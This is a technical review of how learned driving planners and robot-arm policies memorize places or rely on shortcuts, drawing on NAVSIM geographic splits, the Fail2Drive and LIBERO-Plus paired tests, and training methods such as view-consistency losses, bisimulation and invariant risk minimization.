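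The last two columns are stronger evidence of memorization. For DiffusionDrive and DrivoR, the advantage of the original training set almost disappears in places that no training drive had passed. If that set simply taught better driving, the advantage should appear there too. LTF did better in those places after training on the new set, but this result comes from Singapore and disappears when about ten drives by a single vehicle are excluded. The original set's advantage was greatest within two meters of a training drive and not clearly different from zero beyond five.

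The places without a training drive account for only 1,172 scenes, 739 of them in Singapore, so the division could partly reflect differences between cities. But the same pattern appears within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh for all three planners, although it is weak for DrivoR in Boston. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times on each set, and every pairing of the runs showed a loss. They trained DrivoR only once on each set.

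Most of the loss comes from scenes where the plan fails completely. The share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive, from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR, and from 12.1% to 15.1% for LTF. The average score on the remaining scenes fell by no more than 1.4 points.

A plan can score zero without being dangerous. On a narrow road in Pittsburgh, two planners trained on the new set steered a few decimeters too far left, and their scores fell from 98 to 0. About half of DrivoR's loss comes from plans that leave the road by less than half a meter. DiffusionDrive loses the most from plans that leave the road by more than half a meter, which is a more serious error.

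### Maps of roads that no camera sees

DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map of their surroundings, so Poh and colleagues could check directly for memorized places. They measured the overlap between the predicted and actual road, as a fraction of the area covered by either. They did this separately for the parts of the map visible to the sensors and for the 65% that was outside the camera images or hidden behind something.

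| Overlap for the road | Visible | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, original training set | 0.659 | 0.654 |
| DiffusionDrive, separate places | 0.538 | 0.480 |
| LTF, original training set | 0.634 | 0.594 |
| LTF, separate places | 0.538 | 0.396 |

The copies trained on separate places still achieve an overlap of 0.40 to 0.48, probably because any planner can guess some of a hidden road, for instance by continuing a visible lane. But after training on the original set, DiffusionDrive predicted hidden road almost as well as visible road, and hidden lane center lines slightly better than visible ones, with an overlap of 0.354 against 0.324. Neither planner uses earlier images, so neither could have seen these roads a moment before.

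In one scene, the planners trained on the original set also left out an area that looked drivable in the images but was missing from the official map. They reproduced the map they had learned instead of what the cameras showed.

The steering targets alone are apparently enough to make a planner memorize places. When Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and LTF again without the task of drawing maps, DiffusionDrive lost 5.5 points instead of 5.6, and LTF lost 5.8 instead of 3.5. These figures come from one training run per version, but DrivoR, which never had a map task, also lost points.

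On nuScenes, a geographic split reduced the mapping accuracy of the planner SparseDrive by 59% and raised its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%. This supports the NAVSIM results, but it is weaker evidence because the test scenes changed along with the training scenes.

### Whether both results can be right

Löwens and colleagues reject memorization as the main explanation for DrivoR's performance, and Poh and colleagues' results are consistent with that. DrivoR scored 89.72 in places it was not trained on, far more than the 62.82 of a planner given only the car's own motion. But three of the leading camera-based planners score between 93.5 and 93.8 on the original benchmark, so differences in how well they memorize places could easily change their order.

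Poh and colleagues' Pittsburgh tests are harder to reconcile. They repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on the original benchmark's recorded scenes. When Pittsburgh was left out of training, the two planners lost 10.8 and 10.6 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities. The network that receives only the car's own motion lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

Removing a whole city from the training set also removes its typical streets and buildings, so the drop in score could come from unfamiliar surroundings as well as from losing memorized places. The geographic split helps separate these two causes because its training set still includes other parts of Pittsburgh. DiffusionDrive still lost 16.1 points in the parts of Pittsburgh that drives in the original training set had passed through, but only 2.7 elsewhere in the city.

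The tests also differ in their images. Löwens and colleagues used the full NAVSIM v2 score, which includes images generated from shifted positions. Poh and colleagues used only the first stage of NAVSIM v2, which uses recorded images. In that test, leaving out Pittsburgh lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 19.4 points and LTF's by 15.9.

The generated images can't easily explain the whole disagreement. LTF's first-stage score fell from 62.3 to 46.4. Because the final score is the product of the two stage scores, LTF's second-stage score would have to rise by about a third to keep the total the same. For its total to rise, DrivoR must have either lost much less than LTF in the first stage or gained considerably in the second.

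Cao and colleagues report that LTF scored 62.3 on the recorded images of NAVSIM v2 and 61.0 on generated images from the same positions, so generated images seem to preserve most of what LTF uses, possibly including whatever identifies the place. LTF scored only 44.2 on generated images from the shifted positions. Remembering where earlier drivers went may be less useful when the car first has to get back into its lane, but nobody has measured this.

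The choice of planner probably matters too. DrivoR lost the least of the three planners on the geographic split, although it lost 9.1 points in the parts of Pittsburgh where a training drive had passed. Chance may also have contributed. Löwens and colleagues give one score for each training set, without a margin of error. On the full NAVSIM v2 benchmark, their DrivoR scored 46.7 and another group's scored 48.9, so a rise of 3.7 points may partly reflect differences between training runs.

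To settle the matter, researchers would need to train DrivoR and LTF several times, with and without data from Pittsburgh, and test every copy on three versions of the same scenes: recorded images, generated images from the same position, and generated images from shifted positions. If leaving out Pittsburgh lowered both planners' scores on the images from the original position but not on those from shifted positions, the shift would explain the disagreement. If it lowered only LTF's scores, the difference between the planners would explain it. Researchers could not include DiffusionDrive because the generated scenes contain no lidar data.

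A geographic split of NAVSIM v2 would be more thorough but slower to build, since each new scene takes one to two hours to reconstruct. Another option is to change the generated images, for example by moving a kerb, and see whether the planner follows the kerb's new position or its old one.

None of these experiments would show that a planner reacts to traffic. In a new city, a planner can still detect the road layout from its cameras and drive cautiously while ignoring other road users. Researchers can detect this with a test like the one with stored features, or with a closed-loop test in which traffic forces the planner to react.

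### Stored maps and hidden memorization

It is fine for a self-driving car to use stored information about a street. Human drivers benefit from familiar roads, and many automated systems carry detailed maps. When a map is stored openly, engineers know what it contains and when someone recorded it, and they can correct it, switch it off or test the car with a faulty one. They can't do any of this with streets memorized in a network's weights, and a benchmark score that depends on those memorized streets may be mistaken for evidence that the network can detect the road from camera images.

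*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) is designed to use stored images. It uses Google Street View pictures spaced five meters apart along each lane and stores a list of features for each picture. As the car drives, the program retrieves 20 of these lists, covering about 100 meters of the intended route. A learned gate controls how strongly the lists influence the planner, which also receives its usual camera data.

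In one example, the route turned left toward a crossing not yet in the cameras' view. With stored images, the planner planned an average speed of 18.2 km/h, compared with 24.2 km/h without them. On NAVSIM v2, adding stored images raised LTF's score from 24.7 to 32.4 but DrivoR's only from 48.9 to 49.6. Löwens and colleagues likewise found little benefit when they gave DrivoR both cameras and stored features. Its score stayed at 93.7 on the original NAVSIM and rose from 61.0 to 63.2 on Bench2Drive.

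Since knowing the road layout raises NAVSIM scores so much, PriorEye's gains there may overstate its value in traffic. Its results with damaged images are more persuasive. When Yeon and colleagues covered the camera images with artificial mud, the GTRS-Dense planner's score fell by 53.2% without stored images and by 32.5% with them.

Stored images can also fail to match the scene, so PriorEye includes learned fallback tokens that do not depend on the location and that the planner can use instead. Yeon and colleagues tested this by supplying images from a place 500 m away. Without the fallback, the score dropped by 19.6%, to well below that of the planner with no stored images. With the fallback, it dropped by 6.8% and stayed slightly above that planner's score.

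Images from half a kilometer away are relatively easy to recognize as wrong. An old image of the right street, taken before workers moved the lanes, would be harder to reject because nearly everything else in it still matches the street. Yeon and colleagues did not test this case, and their system cannot yet update its stored images or discard outdated ones.

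## What happens when the scene changes

A tester can find out what a policy relies on by running it twice through the same place with the same traffic and changing one thing between the runs. If the results differ consistently, the change caused the difference. A simulator can produce as many of these pairs as the tester wants.

### Why the runs come in pairs

Suppose a planner completes 80 of 100 ordinary routes and 60 of 100 routes with unfamiliar obstacles. If the two sets are in different places, the second may simply have narrower roads or heavier traffic. If each route in the second set copies one in the first and adds only the obstacle, these explanations no longer apply. The effect of the change is

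Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − yᵢ′)

where yᵢ is 1 if the planner completes route i in its original form and 0 if it fails, yᵢ′ is the same for the changed form, and N is the number of pairs. With invented numbers, the 100 pairs might divide as follows:

| | Succeeds after the change | Fails after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds before | 58 | 22 |
| Fails before | 2 | 18 |

Δ is (22 − 2)/100, or 20 points. The 18 routes that the planner fails both before and after the change cancel out, which helps reduce the standard error to about 4.5 points, compared with about 6.3 for two unrelated sets of 100 routes. The 22 routes that the planner fails only after the change are the ones worth watching on video.

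How to interpret Δ depends on whether the change in the scene should affect the planner's action. A new obstacle should, for example, but a new billboard should not. A planner that ignores its cameras would pass every billboard test, so a good set of tests needs both kinds of change.

### Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a paired test in the CARLA simulator, with 100 pairs of routes averaging 219 m each. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or is an ordinary stretch of road. The other keeps the same road, starting positions and traffic, but adds one of 17 new types of scene. In some, an animal crosses where CARLA would have a pedestrian, or unfamiliar objects block the lane. Others contain things the car should ignore, such as roadworks in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop.

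They tested seven learned planners and a rule-based expert, and averaged three runs with different random seeds:

| Planner | Input | Success, original routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
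| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | Exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The success rates of the seven learned planners fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. Their mean success rate fell from 63% to 48%.

Relative figures mean little for a planner that seldom succeeds in the first place. On routes where the car has to steer around something, UniAD's score rose by 84% after the change, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore limit their closer analysis to HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. For this they combine the success rate S with Bench2Drive's driving score D, which also penalizes infractions, in a harmonic mean:

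2DS / (D + S)

On this combined score, the four planners lost 7.2% on average when they had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar, 33.6% when they had to steer around it, and 53.6% when the scene called for behavior that is rare in CARLA's training data, such as waiting in front of a blocked road. Distractions mostly had little effect. The planners had therefore learned to slow down for objects ahead in a fairly general way, but HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted more reliably to deer and zebras, which have long legs like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

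### The printed wall and the blocked road

In the most extreme scene, a wall stands across the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes it. In four of the five cases, the wall has a full-size picture of a road on it. Each of the four planners' combined scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the picture and even correctly identified a vehicle in it. TransFuser++ has lidar as well as cameras, and lidar measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it, but TransFuser++ also drove into the wall.

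The planners also failed at the fifth wall, which shows plain brick, so the picture cannot fully explain the failures. Each changed route in these pairs is compared with an empty road, so the 100-point drop combines the effects of an unfamiliar object and a maneuver the planners had not learned. Comparing the brick wall with a printed wall at the same spot would isolate the effect of the picture.

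In another type of scene, trucks, vans or hay bales block the road completely. TransFuser++ lost only 26.7% here, so it often did stop. In one failure, it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed, so better perception would not have prevented that crash.

SimLingo's score also fell, from 98.5 to 19.7, on roads where a small group of pedestrians walks ahead in the car's lane, and it hit someone in 87% of runs. SimLingo can describe in words what it is doing, and in these runs it often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. It had learned to follow vehicles but apparently not pedestrians.

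### Exact positions did not prevent shortcuts

PlanT 2.0 uses privileged information from the simulator, including the exact positions of objects, instead of camera images, so it can't misjudge a distance or mistake a picture for a road. It had the best score of the seven learned planners on the original routes, but it lost 25.0% of that score on the changed routes and ended up below TransFuser++.

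In CARLA's standard roadworks scene, the car has to drive around an obstruction marked by a large warning sign and a row of traffic cones. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 in this scene, but when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the sign, it scored 0. In another scene, they placed a single mailbox on the center line, roughly where a cone would stand, and PlanT 2.0 swerved widely although its lane was clear. Together, the two results are much stronger evidence than either alone that PlanT 2.0 had learned a shortcut, which was to swerve for cones, or objects placed like them, rather than for a blocked lane.

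Replacing the images with a list of objects and their coordinates did not remove the correlation behind this shortcut, because cones and lane changes still occurred together in the training data.

TransFuser++ also failed completely when the warning sign was missing, but it had scored only 33.2 with the sign in place. SimLingo, which has no lidar, fell from 75.7 to 56.1. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that TransFuser++ had learned the sign's particular shape in the lidar data. That is plausible, but the two planners differ in many other ways. Running TransFuser++ with the sign visible only to its cameras, and then only to its lidar, would be a better test.

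The rule-based expert lost 1.7% of its combined score. This shows that the new scenes can be solved with exact data from the simulator, so an impossible task does not explain why the learned planners failed. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the expert to handle these scenes, so its score is not evidence that hand-written rules cope better with surprises.

### The same kind of test for robot arms

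*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 altered versions of the simulated LIBERO tasks. Each version changes one of seven things: the arrangement of objects, the position of the outside camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, or the amount of noise in the images. For example, the instruction might become longer and less direct, or the camera might move up to twice as far away.

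OpenVLA, an early open vision-language-action model, succeeded in 76.5% of the original tasks but only 15.6% of the altered ones. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version with a different training method and an extra camera on the arm's wrist, fell from 97.1% to 69.6%. Its success rate was 93.3% with new backgrounds, 56.4% with a moved camera and 31.9% with a new starting pose.

The camera score depends heavily on the wrist camera, which the test does not move. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored only 10.4% when the outside camera moved. Fei and colleagues also blacked out the outside camera, and three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both views black, success was close to zero. A policy may therefore score well under camera changes because it can do without the outside view, rather than because it can handle a new angle.

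High scores on reworded instructions can be misleading for a similar reason. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 79.5% of tasks with reworded instructions, but on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues told it to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object. The model was ignoring the words, which rewording could not reveal because the correct action stayed the same until the instruction named a new target.

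Similarly, several models performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target had moved, which suggests that they had partly memorized where to reach.

### Later scores and what the models were trained on

A higher score on LIBERO-Plus is impressive only if the policy has not practiced on similar changes. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on altered scenes, its success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, which says little about changes outside that training. The first four policies below learned from the standard LIBERO demonstrations alone:

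| Policy | Total | Camera moved | New starting pose | Objects rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 15.6% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 28.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 74.2% |
| SimpleMemVLA | 78.4% | 76.9% | 68.4% | 78.0% |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| ΔWAM | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% |

The SimpleMemVLA results come from *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose policy receives a video of the recent past instead of a single outside image. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the ABot-M0 policy with a newer image-and-text model as its base. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.3% for another policy with standard training, which reuses internal computations from earlier successes. The same policy scored 73.2% without this memory.

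These scores are well above OpenVLA's, so vision-language-action models need not be as fragile as those Fei and colleagues tested in 2025. But the three 2026 policies trained only on standard demonstrations still fail at about a fifth of altered tasks, although SimpleMemVLA and ABot-M0 succeed at roughly 97% of the ordinary ones.

The highest total in the table, from *ΔWAM* (2026), needs more caution. The paper describes a policy that learns to predict future video along with its actions, giving extra weight to the parts of the video that the robot's movements affect. It says that training used "the official demonstrations", which could mean those of LIBERO or the altered ones of LIBERO-Plus.

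The total is also hard to reconcile with the scores for each type of change. *ΔWAM* defines it as all successes divided by all test cases. Ma and colleagues list how many tasks of each type LIBERO-Plus contains, for example 1,599 with a moved camera. Weighting ΔWAM's seven scores by these numbers gives 82.8%, not the reported 87.8%. The same calculation for π0.5, the strongest competitor in that comparison, gives 85.6%, close to its reported 85.7%. ΔWAM's test may have contained a different mix of tasks, but π0.5 would score higher on the standard mix.

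The same model can also get very different scores. The same comparison lists π0 twice, with a total of 53.6% in one entry and 69.4% in the other, which comes from a rerun. With a moved camera, the two scores are 13.8% and 61.0%. A gap of a few points between policies from different laboratories is therefore weak evidence that one design is more robust.

### Whether failure is sudden

PlanT 2.0's fall from 100 to 0 looks like a sudden failure, but a small change inside a network can produce a large change in what the car does. Suppose a planner changes lanes if

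0.8c + b > 0.5

where c is the fraction of the usual cones that are present and b is the contribution of everything else in the scene, including the obstruction. If b is 0.3, the left side is 1.1 with all the cones and 0.3 with none. As cones disappear, this sum falls steadily, but the car keeps changing lanes until only a quarter of them are left. It then stops changing lanes altogether.

The average success rate over many scenes may still fall gradually. If b is 0.3 in every scene, they all fail at the same point, and the success rate drops there from 100% to 0%. If b is spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, each scene has its own tipping point, and the success rate falls in a straight line as the cones disappear. A steep drop in the average therefore requires both a threshold and similar scenes. Fail2Drive has only about six pairs for each type of scene, and its roadworks all come from the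 same CARLA template, so similar tipping points would not be surprising.

A small change in the path can also change the outcome abruptly. A path slightly too far to the left causes no harm until the car touches something. Similarly, some plans at unvisited places scored zero because they left the road by a few decimeters.

However, Fail2Drive compares only two conditions, such as a scene with all the cones and one with none, so it can't show whether performance fell suddenly or gradually between them. To find out, testers would have to remove the cones one at a time and repeat each run often enough to estimate a success rate.

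When Gerstenecker and colleagues covered stop signs with various textures, only SimLingo, one of the four planners tested, was affected. Its stop violations rose from 6% to 33% of runs, and they occurred with the snow and stickers that hid most of the sign. SimLingo usually still recognized the sign but stopped too far from the line. This looks more like gradual degradation, although the textures differ in more than how much of the sign they cover.

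LIBERO-Plus sorts its tasks into five levels of difficulty, and Fei and colleagues plot success falling from the first level to the fifth for four types of change. This decline is no evidence that models fail gradually, because they set the levels by how well four models performed, not by how far the camera moved or how much the light changed. Suppose they had put the tasks that all four models completed in level 1, those that three completed in level 2, and so on. The models' average success would then be 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, even if each model failed abruptly at its own threshold.

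The 2026 totals average over small and large changes, so they don't show where each policy starts to fail. The benchmark's physical settings would allow a better test. For instance, its camera moves to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance and turns by 2° to 10°. Plotting success against distance or angle, separately for each task, would show where each policy starts to fail and whether that point differs between tasks.

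For a passenger, the failure may also be sudden in time, because a car can drive normally right up to the scene it cannot handle. For example, TransFuser++ planned to drive at full speed toward a vehicle it had detected, so the planned speed would not have warned a passenger.

### From simulators to real roads and kitchens

Simulators are good at showing that a particular weakness exists, because a tester can repeat the same junction exactly, remove one cone and let the car crash. Fail2Drive's scenes are evidence that several leading planners had learned CARLA's usual patterns instead of a general rule about free and blocked space.

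They are much weaker evidence about how often real cars fail. The number of failures per kilometer is

Σₖ fₖ pₖ

where fₖ is how often scene k occurs per kilometer and pₖ is the probability that the car fails in it. Fail2Drive estimates pₖ for simulated versions of 17 types of scene but not fₖ. With invented numbers, a scene that occurs once in 10 million km and always causes a failure adds 0.1 failures per million km. One that occurs every 1,000 km and causes a failure 1% of the time adds 10. A wall with a picture of a road on it may well matter less in practice than a slightly unusual row of cones.

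Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. It is doubtful that it is necessary for a system that learned from real traffic. Such a system may have seen thousands of differently marked roadworks and still fail in CARLA because the simulated images look artificial. The results are most informative about planners that, like most of those tested, learned to drive in CARLA.

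In a real kitchen, several things usually differ at once. Fei and colleagues therefore also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts for each combination. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is negative when

s₁₁ < s₁₀ s₀₁ / s₀₀

The right-hand side is the success rate to expect if each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. In the first experiment, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time with no change, 59.7% with a moved camera and 76.7% with noisy images, which gives an expected rate of 47.2% with both changes. The measure was consistently negative, so combined changes reduced success more than this calculation predicts. Tests that alter one thing at a time may therefore overestimate how well a robot will do in a new kitchen,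 where several things differ at once.

LIBERO-Plus also leaves out much of what makes kitchens difficult for robots. None of its seven changes affects physical properties such as how slippery a plate is or how soft a tomato is, and its images come from a simulator.

A few real-robot tests in *ΔWAM* suggest that simulated scores can overstate how well a model copes with even purely visual changes. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 succeeded in 94.6% of tasks with new backgrounds. On a real two-armed robot that had to move ingredients in a given order, π0.5's average progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 to 0.10 when the tabletop background changed. ΔWAM's progress fell from 0.63 to 0.60. Each real-robot figure comes from only three trials, and the robot and task differ from those in the simulator, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

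## Training methods that reduce reliance on context

A policy usually comes to depend on a particular camera angle, tabletop or town because nothing in its training discourages this. To reduce this dependence, developers can change the training recordings, change the loss that shapes the features, or keep adjusting the policy after deploying it somewhere new. Most of these methods work well for kinds of variation already present in training, but much less reliably for other kinds.

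### Recording in more places

The most direct remedy is to record the task in more places. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) separately varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations for tasks such as pouring water, then tested the robots in new places. Performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people then spent an afternoon recording two further tasks in many places, and the resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects.

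Under a power law, the failure rate in new places is roughly cN^(−α), where N is the number of training places and c and α are constants. In a hypothetical example, a robot that fails in 40% of attempts after training in four homes and 20% after 16 will fail in 10% after 64 and 5% after 256. Each halving of the failure rate takes four times as many homes. Another hundred recordings in the same kitchen add little because they repeat the same combination of sink, camera and movement.

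Physical Intelligence ran a similar test with π0.5. After training in about 100 environments, the model did nearly as well in the test homes as a version whose training data included those homes.

Fine-tuning on narrow data can undo the benefit of varied earlier training. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO's simulated tasks, recorded from one fixed camera. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 91.1% of attempts with the camera in its usual place and in 16.8% when the camera moved. π0's varied earlier training had not prevented a similar failure when Xing and colleagues fine-tuned it on data that tied each object to a camera.

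### Altered copies of the images

Image augmentation produces variety from existing recordings. During training, a program crops, recolors or blurs each image, or replaces its background, and keeps the recorded action. The quantity to minimize becomes

L(θ) = E[ℓ(π_θ(t(o)), a)]

where t is a randomly chosen alteration and the average is over recordings and alterations. Since the action a stays the same whatever t does to the image, the policy learns to ignore those changes.

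This works only if the alteration leaves the right action unchanged. A slight color change doesn't affect how to respond to a parked car, but a large one could make a red traffic light look green. Shifting a road image sideways makes the car appear to be in a different part of the lane, so the steering has to change too. NVIDIA's engineers corrected the steering in this way for DAVE-2's side cameras.

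A more basic limit is that the average covers only the alterations that someone thought of. For example, a developer in Boston who plans to expand to Singapore can mirror every image and reverse the steering to produce traffic that keeps to the left, though the lettering on signs will be backward. If nobody thinks of mirroring the images, thousands of recolored copies will not prepare the car for left-hand traffic. Augmentation thus brings back the problem of writing a list by hand, though the list now contains the things to ignore.

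### Two views of the same moment

Ordinary augmentation trains on each altered image separately. Huang and colleagues also compare the policy's outputs for two views of the same moment. They reset the simulator to moments from 2,000 demonstrations and rendered each from the usual camera and a moved one. This gave them 338,575 pairs in which both images have the same objects, robot, instruction and correct action.

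π0.5 generates actions by flow matching, so it learns to predict a direction u from random noise to the expert's actions. Let v and v′ be its predictions for the two views. The training loss is

½(‖v − u‖² + ‖v′ − u‖²) + λ‖v − v′‖²

The first part is ordinary training on both images. The second part, the consistency term, penalizes the policy for giving different answers. It may seem redundant, because both predictions already have the same target. But the first part can also be written as

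‖m − u‖² + ‖d‖²

where m is the average of the two predictions and d is half their difference. Ordinary training therefore penalizes disagreement exactly as much as an error in the average. With the settings that Huang and colleagues used, the consistency term makes disagreement count about 2.8 times as much.

If u is 10 and the two predictions are 9 and 12, their average is off by 0.5 and half their difference is 1.5, so the ordinary loss is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. Two identical predictions of about 11.58 have the same ordinary loss. The consistency term raises the loss for 9 and 12 to about 6.6 but leaves the loss for the identical predictions at 2.5. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the identical predictions, whose error does not depend on the camera.

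Huang and colleagues tested each policy on the LIBERO-Plus tasks with a moved camera, three times per task:

| Fine-tuning | Usual camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Public recordings from many cameras | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Re-rendered pairs | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Re-rendered pairs with consistency term | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Consistency term between mismatched moments | 50.8% | 25.8% |

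Most of the improvement comes from the varied views. The consistency term adds 7.4 points. This comparison is unusually well controlled because the third and fourth rows use the same images and training budget, with three training runs each. In the last row, the term compared views of different moments, which pushed the policy toward giving the same action everywhere. That version failed, so the benefit depends on pairing views of the same moment rather than on smoother predictions in general.

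These scores are not comparable with most other LIBERO-Plus results. Huang and colleagues blanked the wrist camera, so the policies could not rely on it.

The training cameras also came from the same range of positions as the test cameras. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues left parts of that range out of training. The consistency term still helped when the test camera was further around the table, further away or more rotated than in training. However, it didn't help with every new kind of view. When training included camera elevations of 0° and 8° and the test used 15°, the term made the policy worse in both training runs. It also lowered success with the usual camera.

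On a real robot, Huang and colleagues recorded each demonstration with three cameras at once and then tested the robot with a single camera in three new positions. The consistency term raised success from 48 to 67 out of 90 attempts. With the camera in one of the training positions, the two policies did about equally well, at 80 and 79 out of 90. On the hardest task, taking headphones off a stand, success from the new positions rose from 5 to 14 out of 30. Many of the remaining failures happened when the new view hid the thin headband, which the consistency term cannot correct.

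The main practical obstacle is the need for pairs, since most robot datasets show each moment from only one outside camera. Matching similar moments from separate recordings is risky because wrong pairs do a lot of damage, as the last row of the table shows.

### Bisimulation

Pairs of views tell the policy which images are equivalent. With bisimulation, a learner works this out from rewards and from what happens next. Two observations x and y are equivalent, written x ~ y, if for every action a

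R(x, a) = R(y, a) and P(G | x, a) = P(G | y, a) for every group G

R is the reward, or its distribution if it varies. Each group G is a set of equivalent observations, and P(G | x, a) is the probability that the next observation is in G. The groups are defined in terms of themselves, but a computer can find them by starting with one large group and splitting it until both conditions hold. Strictly, x and y should be whole histories of images and actions, because a single image does not contain the state.

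Two images of the junction with the half-hidden pedestrian show the car, the van and the pedestrian in the same positions, but one has shops in the background and the other has a park. Every action, including braking, has the same reward in both images and leads to the same groups of next images. The two images are therefore equivalent, and an encoder can give them identical features. In a third image, the pedestrian faces away from the road. Keeping the same speed for the next tenth of a second has the same reward as in the other two images, because nobody would be hit that soon. Comparing only immediate rewards would miss that the pedestrian is less likely to be in the road a second later, which puts this image in a different group.

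In theory, a policy that receives only the group loses nothing it needs to maximize the reward. In practice, the definition is hard to turn into a training method. Zhang and colleagues, whose encoder for highway driving was meant to discard clouds and time of day, turned it into a distance:

distance = difference in reward + γ × difference between the predicted next features

They trained the encoder so that distances between features matched this value. But if every reward so far has been 0, an encoder that gives every image the same features satisfies the formula. Freed and colleagues call such distance measures brittle and sensitive to their settings.

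The VIBES method applies two tests to the features. The first checks whether the features and the action are enough to predict the reward. The second compares two predictions of the next features. One uses only the present features and the action, and the other comes from a network that also receives the complete history of images. If the network with the history predicts better, the present features have lost information that matters later, and training changes the encoder to keep it.

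An encoder that keeps everything passes both tests, so neither test makes it discard the shops. Freed and colleagues therefore limit how much information the features can hold by fixing their overall size and adding a little noise. The theory shows that good features will contain enough information, but experiments are needed to check whether this limit removes the right details.

VIBES averaged 701 on the Distracting Control Suite, a set of six simulated tasks with added visual distractions. HRSSM, another bisimulation-based method, scored 599, and the method of Zhang and colleagues scored 68. Three agents trained with standard image augmentation scored between 265 and 343, although Freed and colleagues took those figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the agents. Without the rival network, VIBES still scored 606.

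The largest gain was in a task where an arm has to reach a randomly placed target. VIBES scored 930, and no competing method scored more than 598. Freed and colleagues suspect that many methods focus on what the agent's actions can change, which does not include the target's position. In this task, VIBES also learned to give similar features to scenes in which the arm and the target were rotated together about the center, since the same movement solves both.

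On the walking task, VIBES scored 574, lower than the 744 scored by a method called CoRe. The test backgrounds were videos the agents had not seen, but training had included other moving videos, so the test covered only new examples of a familiar kind of distraction. All testing was in simulation.

Bisimulation also cannot prevent reliance on a correlation that always holds in training. In CoinRun's training levels, features representing only the end wall would have predicted the reward as well as features representing the coin.

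### Invariant risk minimization

Training data may contain exceptions to the usual link between context and action, but too few to change what a model learns from ordinary training. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to use these exceptions. The method requires recordings sorted by environment, such as by town, and looks for features that have the same relation to the right action in every environment.

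In the earlier braking example, suppose the background predicts the right action in 98% of scenes in one town and 90% in another, while the pedestrian's movements predict it in 92% of scenes in both. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from the two towns produces a policy that follows the background, which is right in 94% of all scenes. But that policy should be 98% confident in the first town and 90% confident in the second, so no single confidence level suits both. A policy that follows the pedestrian should be 92% confident in both towns. Invariant risk minimization selects the pedestrian policy because the relation it uses is stable, even though it makes more errors in training. In a third town where the background is right in only 10% of scenes and the pedestrian's movements are still right in 92%, this reduces the error rate from 90% to 8%.

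The exact version requires solving one optimization problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

Σ_e [R_e(π) + λ (dR_e(wπ)/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w multiplies all the policy's outputs. If slightly larger outputs would reduce the loss in one town and slightly smaller ones would reduce it in another, the derivatives are not zero, and this adds a penalty to the training loss. In an experiment with colored digits, color predicted the label well in two training environments but indicated the wrong label in the test environment. A model trained the ordinary way classified 17% of the test digits correctly, and one trained with invariant risk minimization classified 67% correctly. The best possible result was 75%, because a quarter of the digits were deliberately mislabeled.

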